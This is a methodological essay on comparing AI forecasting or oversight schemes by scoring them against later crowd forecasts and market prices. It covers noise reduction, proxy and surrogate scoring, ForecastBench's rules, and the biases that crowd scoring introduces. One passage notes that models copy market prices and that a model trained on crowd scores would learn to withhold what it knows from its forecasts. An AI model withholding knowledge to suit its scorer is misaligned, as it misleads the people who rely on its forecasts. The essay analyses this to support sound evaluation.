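An experiment with 1,500 questions isn't finished until the last one resolves. That may take a year for drug approvals, and a question about whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030 may stay open until then. Forecasters and traders revise their probabilities as news comes in, long before a question resolves, so a researcher could use a later crowd forecast in place of the outcome. A crowd forecast is the combined probability of many forecasters or the price on a prediction market. Both schemes forecast today, and a month or two later the researcher checks which was closer to the crowd's new forecast.

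The drawback is that a crowd forecast is also a judgment, and forecasting questions were attractive because their answers didn't depend on anyone's judgment.

### How much noise the crowd removes

With outcome X, A's Brier score minus B's is (a − b)(a + b − 2X). Putting the later crowd forecast M in place of X gives

(a − M)² − (b − M)² = (a − b)(a + b − 2M)

Once both schemes have answered, only M can still vary, so the variance of the score difference is 4(a − b)² times the variance of M, rather than the earlier 4(a − b)² times p(1 − p).

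Suppose the right probability is 0.5, and in two months the crowd forecast M is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7. M is then always 0.2 from its average, so its variance is 0.04, compared with 0.25 for the outcome. If the two schemes' forecasts are ten percentage points apart and one of them is right, the comparison needs 785 × 0.04 ÷ 0.25, or about 126 questions, instead of 785.

The missing 0.21 is the uncertainty that remains after those two months, since an event with a probability of 0.3 or 0.7 has an outcome variance of 0.21. If the crowd's later forecast is right given what people know by then, the two parts always add up:

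p(1 − p) = variance of M + average of M(1 − M)

On the drug question, the company has an 85% chance of filing by the end of March. If it files, a well-informed crowd moves from 0.70 to about 0.82, and if it doesn't, the crowd drops to 0. Scored against the crowd in early April, A does better by 0.034 after a filing and worse by 0.13 without one. The average difference is still about 0.01 in A's favour, but its variance is 41% of what it would be with the final outcome, so the researcher needs fewer than half as many questions and gets the result nine months earlier.

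Real market prices suggest that the reduction in questions can be larger. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared two market prices for each of 3,175 resolved ForecastBench questions. The average Brier score was 0.0843 for the earlier price and 0.0767 for the price ten days later. If both prices were right given what traders knew at the time, the difference of 0.0076 is the average squared movement of the price over those ten days. This is the variance when scoring forecasts against the later price, compared with 0.0843 when scoring against outcomes. Comparing oversight schemes using the later price would therefore need about a tenth as many questions, if prices move by typical amounts on the questions where the schemes disagree.

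The log score allows the same substitution, because its score difference is also linear in the outcome. Against a crowd forecast of M, a forecast of q scores −M ln q − (1 − M) ln(1 − q). A forecast of 0% or 100% then gets an infinite penalty on every question where the crowd has any doubt, so clamping is even more important than when scoring against outcomes.

### When the substitute is fair

Subtracting the substitute score difference from the true one leaves

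−2(a − b)(X − M)

The method is fair if this averages zero over the questions. The crowd forecast can be far from the outcome on every question, as a forecast of 0.5 always is, as long as its error, X − M, is unrelated to which scheme gave the higher probability. A crowd forecast that reflects all the information available to the schemes meets this condition, because the schemes' disagreement then can't be used to predict the crowd's errors.

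The crowd's errors must also average zero, unless the schemes' forecasts have the same average. Suppose that, on average, the crowd's forecasts are three percentage points too high and A's forecasts are five points higher than B's. Scoring against the crowd then favours A by 2 × 0.05 × 0.03 = 0.003, even if the crowd's error on each question is unrelated to the difference between A's and B's forecasts.

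Adding questions reduces noise but doesn't change this bias. With 1,000 questions and the same noise as in the 0.3-or-0.7 example, the standard error is 0.0013, and two equally good schemes would show a significant difference about two-thirds of the time. The confidence interval of a crowd-scored comparison doesn't account for the bias, so it can be narrow and still exclude the true difference.

### Choosing when to read the crowd

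An early reading has less noise, but gives the crowd less time to learn what the schemes already knew. Suppose the crowd and Scheme B both say 0.50 today. Scheme A has noticed something they missed and says 0.60, which is right. A's true edge is 0.01, but its apparent edge against the crowd is

2 × 0.10 × (average crowd forecast − 0.55)

This is negative until the crowd's average forecast passes 0.55, the midpoint between the schemes. The comparison favours the right scheme only once the crowd has learned more than half of the information behind A's forecast. The table is based on a plausible assumed rate of learning.

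| Time of reading | Average crowd forecast | Variance | A's apparent edge | Questions needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same day | 0.500 | 0 | −0.010 | 1 |
| One month | 0.520 | 0.02 | −0.006 | 174 |
| Three months | 0.580 | 0.06 | 0.006 | 523 |
| Six months | 0.595 | 0.12 | 0.009 | 465 |
| Resolution | 0.600 | 0.24 | 0.010 | 754 |

Scores against the crowd forecast on the first day have no noise, but they favor the wrong scheme every time. After a month, 174 questions would reliably lead to the false conclusion that B is better. The best time to score in this example is around six months, but a researcher can't work that out without knowing how fast the crowd learns.

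Scoring against the crowd forecast on several dates, fixed in advance, gives a partial check. If A's measured advantage keeps rising, the crowd is moving towards A's forecasts, and the latest estimate is probably still too low. An advantage that stays level across the dates is more trustworthy, though it would also stay level if the crowd never got the information behind A's forecasts.

### Proxy scoring rules

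*Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) gives a theory of scoring forecasts against a stand-in for the outcome, called a proxy. It proves that, under the Brier score, honest forecasts get the best expected score if and only if the proxy is unbiased, meaning that it equals the right probability on average, though not necessarily on any single question. The outcome is itself an unbiased proxy, because an event with a 70% chance gives 1 seven times in ten and 0 otherwise, which averages to 0.7.

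For a real proxy, Witkowski and colleagues used the forecasters' own average, pushed away from 50%. They replaced an average of y with y² ÷ [y² + (1 − y)²], which turns 0.70 into 0.84. They explain this adjustment with a coin that is equally likely to land heads 80% of the time or 20% of the time. Two people each see one private flip and then forecast a public one. Someone who has seen heads should forecast a 68% chance of heads. If both people say 68%, both saw heads, and the right forecast is about 76%. The plain average stays at 68% because it treats two pieces of evidence as one.

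They tested this on 98 questions from the Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament for the US intelligence community. From 426 forecasters, they took the 210 pairs who had at least 60 questions in common. For each pair, they used up to 30 questions to choose the better forecaster, either by outcomes or by the proxy, then checked the choice against outcomes on 30 other questions, correcting for the noise in that check. With 30 questions, scoring by outcomes identified the better forecaster an estimated 82% of the time, and scoring by the proxy an estimated 73%.

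With four questions or fewer, the proxy did slightly better than outcomes, as expected from a less noisy measure. With more questions, it improved more slowly and seemed to level off below the success rate of outcomes, which suggests some bias. But this proxy came from the same week as the forecasts it was used to score, so it contained no later news. A later crowd forecast should do better, though the experiment didn't include one.

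### Surrogate scoring rules

A stand-in can also be a yes or no that is sometimes wrong, such as an early press report of a regulator's decision. Surrogate scoring rules correct for this if the error rates are known. Let Z be the reported answer, f₀ the share of "no" events wrongly reported as yes, and f₁ the share of "yes" events wrongly reported as no. For a given outcome X, the average of Z is f₀ + (1 − f₀ − f₁)X. The corrected value

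(Z − f₀) ÷ (1 − f₀ − f₁)

therefore averages X and can replace it in the Brier difference. If both error rates are 10%, a reported yes counts as 1.125 and a reported no as −0.125.

The correction removes bias but adds noise. When the right probability is 0.5, the corrected value has a variance of 0.25 ÷ 0.8² = 0.39, so the comparison that needed 785 true outcomes needs about 1,230 reported ones. The correction also requires knowing the error rates. A researcher can estimate them from how often several stand-ins agree, but only if the stand-ins' errors are independent given the outcome, which is rarely true of people who read the same news.

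In *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, Wang, Liu and Chen (2019) tested five ways of rating forecasters without using outcomes, including proxy scores and surrogate scores, on 14 sets of human forecasts. For each question, they averaged only the answers of the top-rated tenth of forecasters, or of the top ten people if that was more. These averages were more accurate than forecasts combined in four existing ways, and the choice of rating method made no significant difference. Ratings made without outcomes evidently carry information about skill, but picking good forecasters out of a mixed crowd is easier than telling apart two sensible schemes that differ by ten points.

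### How ForecastBench uses the crowd

ForecastBench asks 250 questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms in each fortnightly round, and many take months or years to resolve. Under the rules in ForecastBench (2025), the organisers scored these forecasts against the crowd forecast until a question resolved, and against the outcome after that.

The leaderboard now counts only the market questions that have resolved. The July 2024 round for human forecasters had 90 market questions, and Dominus reports that by August 2026 the superforecasters' market score was based on the 57 that had resolved.

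The organisers still use the crowd, but as an opponent. According to Murphy, they subtract the market's own Brier score on each question from the forecaster's, then add back a constant. Apart from that constant, a forecast of q on a question where the market said M gets

(q − X)² − (M − X)² = (q − M)(q + M − 2X)

This is the ordinary difference between the forecaster's score and the market's, with both scored against the outcome. A forecaster who disagrees with the market and is right gets credit, which would not happen if forecasts were scored against the market's forecast. Subtracting the market's score allows comparisons between forecasters who answered different questions. When two schemes answer the same questions, the market's score cancels out.

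Since March 2026 the leaderboard has converted the adjusted average into the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds introduced in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*. Index values from different dates are not comparable, because they depend on a constant that changes with the difficulty of the whole pool of questions. Dominus found that the superforecasters' index fell 4.7 points in four months, although their forecasts and their margin over the market were unchanged.

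### A discount for sharing the crowd's errors

All the ways in which crowd scoring goes wrong follow from one line of algebra. Let p be the right probability on the day of the forecasts and c the amount by which the later crowd is too high on average. A's expected score against the crowd is

(a − p)² − 2(a − p)c + c² + variance of M

The first term is the penalty A should receive. The last two are the same for every scheme. The remaining term subtracts twice the product of A's error and the crowd's error, which lowers a scheme's penalty when it is wrong in the same direction as the crowd.

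### A scheme that copies the crowd

A scheme that copies today's price shares all of the price's errors. If the price is typically off by five points and is still off by the same amount when the researcher scores against it, the shared error reduces the scheme's penalty by 2 × 0.05² = 0.005. A scheme whose errors are unrelated to the price's gets no such reduction.

AI models do copy market forecasts when they can see them. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reports that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market forecasts in its prompt and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. People use market forecasts too. One superforecaster on ForecastBench wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

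Copying the market price is hard to beat even when forecasts are scored against outcomes. ForecastBench's own models had a median Brier Index of 51.5 without the market price and 68.1 with it, but submitting that price unchanged would have scored 70.9. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market. Copying would do even better under crowd scoring, with an average score of about 0.008 against the price ten days later, close to the perfect score of 0.

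Copying the crowd's forecast can ruin a comparison of decomposed and holistic forecasts. Suppose both schemes may search the web. The holistic scheme searches for the question, finds a market on it and reports something near the price. The decomposed scheme searches for sub-questions that nobody is betting on. The holistic scheme will win, but the result won't show whether splitting a question helps.

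The remedy is to keep the price from both schemes or give it to both. Leaving it out of the prompt isn't enough to keep it from an AI model. Paleka and colleagues mention a market on whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting and explaining their reasoning there since May 2023, and all of it could have entered a model's training data. A scheme's forecasts can closely match the price without copying, since a good independent forecaster will also be near an accurate price. But if one scheme is much closer to the price than the other on the day of the forecast, the researcher should find out why before scoring either scheme against the crowd.

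### A scheme that knows more than the crowd

The timing table shows the opposite case. A is right, the crowd is ten points too low, and B makes the same mistake as the crowd. A gets no discount and B gets a discount of 0.02, which turns A's true lead of 0.01 into an apparent deficit of 0.01. B would still come out ahead if it shared only part of the crowd's mistake, because any forecast between the right probability and the crowd's forecast scores better than the right probability.

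Some forecasters have information that market prices lack. On 1,610 questions from heavily traded markets, Alur and colleagues found that their AI forecaster was slightly less accurate than the market price, but that combining the two was more accurate than using the price alone, so the forecaster must have added information. Dominus calculates that on the superforecasters' 57 resolved questions, their average Brier score was 0.083 and the market's was 0.100. The interval for that lead runs from 0.002 to 0.035, so it may be small. Any lead they had came from forecasts that differed from the price, and crowd scoring would have counted those differences as errors until the price moved toward their forecasts.

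The problem gets worse if forecasters know how the researcher will score them. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) gives the example of two players who earn a reward when they label a picture with the same word. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to write just "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. Scoring against a combined forecast weakens this incentive to withhold knowledge but doesn't remove it. In one experiment that Lehmann reviews, with 1,284 online participants, people who expected a reward for predicting superforecasters' answers were more accurate than people with no such incentive. But most of those participants had little private knowledge to hide. An AI model trained on crowd scores would learn to leave out of its forecasts anything it knows that the crowd doesn't.

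For now, the crowd often forecasts better than language models in the last days before an event. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* reports that the models absorb new information more slowly than markets as resolution approaches. A late market price is therefore a reasonable standard for scoring the models' forecasts, as long as the relevant knowledge doesn't come from the models themselves.

### Errors that the crowd and the scheme share

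A scheme can share the crowd's errors without seeing the crowd's forecast. The plain average of many people's forecasts tends to be too close to 50%, for the reason the coin example shows. Alur and colleagues find that language models' forecasts are also too close to 50%, often 60% for an event whose right probability is 85%.

Suppose the right probability is 0.90 and the crowd's average is 0.80. Scheme A forecasts 0.90, and Scheme B, which hedges, forecasts 0.75. Scored against outcomes, A's expected squared error is lower by 0.15² = 0.0225. Scored against the crowd, A is off by 0.10 and B by only 0.05, so B appears better by 0.10² − 0.05² = 0.0075. Applying Witkowski and colleagues' formula moves the crowd forecast to 0.94, and A again scores better. The correction works because hedging is known to pull forecasts toward 0.5. But if people and models trained on people's writing both overrate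 the chance that a ceasefire will hold, no formula will reveal that error before the outcomes are known.

### Thin markets

A price based on a few small trades jumps around. If the jumps are unrelated to either scheme's forecasts, they add noise but no bias. In the 0.3-or-0.7 example, random movement with a standard deviation of ten percentage points raises the variance of M from 0.04 to 0.05, and the number of questions needed from 126 to 157. Averaging the price over a week removes much of this noise.

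A stale price does more harm, because if nobody has traded since the day of the forecasts, the later price is the same as the same-day price and the first row of the timing table applies. The researcher should require a minimum amount of trading between the forecast and the date the later price is read, and set that minimum before seeing the scores.

### A crowd that has read the forecasts

Suppose the right probability is 0.50. Scheme B forecasts 0.50, while scheme A forecasts 0.60 and publishes its reasoning. If that reasoning persuades traders to move a fraction k of the way from 0.50 to 0.60, A's apparent edge over B is 0.02k − 0.01. If they move more than halfway, A scores better than B even though its forecast is worse.

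The same formula describes a crowd that starts at 0.50 and slowly discovers that A was right. A researcher who sees only prices therefore can't tell whether the crowd has learned the truth or been persuaded by A. The researcher can prevent persuasion by keeping the forecasts secret until after recording the later price, and by making sure that nobody with access to them trades. Similar forecasts from other sources are harder to keep out. If many traders use the same AI model as the scheme under test, the price will move towards that model's forecast even if nobody has seen the scheme's answers.

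A published forecast can also change the event itself, for example by leading a company to delay its filing. Waiting for the outcome doesn't solve that problem.

### Which failures matter for schemes meant to exceed human judgment

A researcher can mostly prevent copying and thin markets from distorting a comparison by choosing questions carefully and controlling what the schemes see. Superior knowledge and shared errors are more serious problems for scalable oversight, because they do the most damage when the scheme works. Such a scheme is meant to be right where ordinary judgment is wrong. On those questions, scoring against the crowd reduces the ordinary scheme's penalty but not the better scheme's, and the reduction grows with the square of the crowd's error.

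Traders who read the arguments from a debate or consultancy are as open to persuasion as the judge, so their forecast can't be used to test whether a scheme resists misleading arguments.

Crowd scoring is safer for schemes that are still clearly worse than the market, as most entries on ForecastBench are. It also helps researchers reject poor versions of a prompt early, before using a full set of resolved questions to test the rest.

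### Correcting the crowd with resolved questions

If some questions have resolved, the researcher can measure the crowd's bias on those and subtract it. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference, and Ashouritaklimi and colleagues' method of choosing test items rests on the same idea. Let Hᵢ be A's advantage on question i when the crowd is the judge, and Gᵢ its advantage when the outcome is. With N questions in all, of which n have resolved, the estimate of the edge is

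(average of Hᵢ over all N questions) + (average of Gᵢ − Hᵢ over the n resolved questions)

The second average estimates the bias of the first. If the resolved questions are a random sample of the whole set, the estimate is right on average, however inaccurate the crowd forecast is.

Suppose 1,000 questions have crowd forecasts and 200 of them have resolved. Scored against the crowd, A is better by 0.004 on all 1,000 questions and by 0.005 on the 200. Scored against outcomes, A is better by 0.013 on the 200. Scoring against the crowd therefore understated A's advantage on the 200 by 0.008, so the corrected estimate for all 1,000 is 0.004 + 0.008 = 0.012.

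If the crowd's errors can't be predicted from its forecast, the variance of the estimate is Var(H)/N + Var(G − H)/n. The table applies this formula to 1,000 questions, 200 of them resolved, with a right probability of 0.5 and schemes ten points apart.

| Crowd forecast at the reading | Standard error, crowd only | Standard error, corrected | Outcomes needed for the same precision without a crowd |
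|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 or 0.70 | 0.0013 | 0.0066 | 229 |
| 0.10 or 0.90 | 0.0025 | 0.0049 | 410 |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 0.0028 | 0.0042 | 568 |

With the middle row's noise, the corrected estimate is 0.012, with a 95% interval from about 0.002 to 0.022. The 200 outcomes alone would give 0.013, with an interval from −0.001 to 0.027. In this case, using the crowd forecast makes an otherwise inconclusive result significant.

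With the first row's noise, the crowd forecasts on 1,000 questions are worth only 29 extra outcomes after the correction. The correction adds back all the luck that falls between the reading and the resolution, and an early reading leaves most of the luck still to come. Researchers can therefore get the drop from 785 questions to 126 only if they trust the crowd without checking it. If they plan to correct the crowd forecast, they should read it late, when it is nearly certain on most questions.

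The correction can still matter when it is not statistically significant. In the middle row, 200 resolved questions could reliably detect only a bias of 0.012 or more, which is larger than the edge the researcher is looking for. A better safeguard against a useless crowd than dropping the correction is to multiply the crowd's contribution by a weight, estimated by regressing G on H over the resolved questions. The weight is near 1 for a good crowd and near 0 for an uninformative one, in which case the estimate relies on the outcomes alone.

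### Questions that resolve early are not a random sample

A question with a deadline can resolve yes on any day, but it usually can't resolve no until the deadline. So most questions that resolve early are ones where the event happened.

Suppose 1,000 questions have a deadline in a year, each event has a 40% chance of happening, and half of the events that happen do so in the first six months. After six months, 200 questions have resolved, all of them yes. The crowd correctly forecast 40% on every question, while scheme A forecast 42.5% and scheme B forecast 37.5%, so the two schemes are equally good. But over the 200 resolved questions, the crowd's forecasts look 60 points too low, and the correction comes to 2 × 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.06 in A's favour. That is six times the edge a researcher would hope to detect, and it arises entirely because only yes answers resolve early.

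Paleka and colleagues describe the same problem in tests on past events. If someone in 2025 scores a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, the answer must be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. They found that the answers to at least 10% of the questions in one benchmark could be deduced this way. Their rule is to use a question only if every possible answer could have been known by the time of scoring. For the correction, this means leaving each question out until its deadline has passed, even if the event has already happened.

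That removes the bias towards yes, but questions with near deadlines may still differ from questions with distant ones. The researcher can reduce the difference by writing each question so that it works with a deadline either three months or a year away, then choosing the deadline at random. The near and distant questions will then match in topic, though a crowd may still forecast three months ahead better than a year ahead.

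If every question has the same deadline, as with 50 state elections on one day, the correction can't be made until all the outcomes arrive together. It is still useful when outcomes are available but slow to check. If an expert needs 13 minutes per question, as Bosse and colleagues' expert did, checking a random 200 questions instead of all 1,000 saves more than 170 hours.

For questions about the next decade, the researcher has to estimate the correction from questions about the next year or two. The researcher must then assume that the crowd makes the same kind of errors on both, which nobody can test until the long-range questions resolve.
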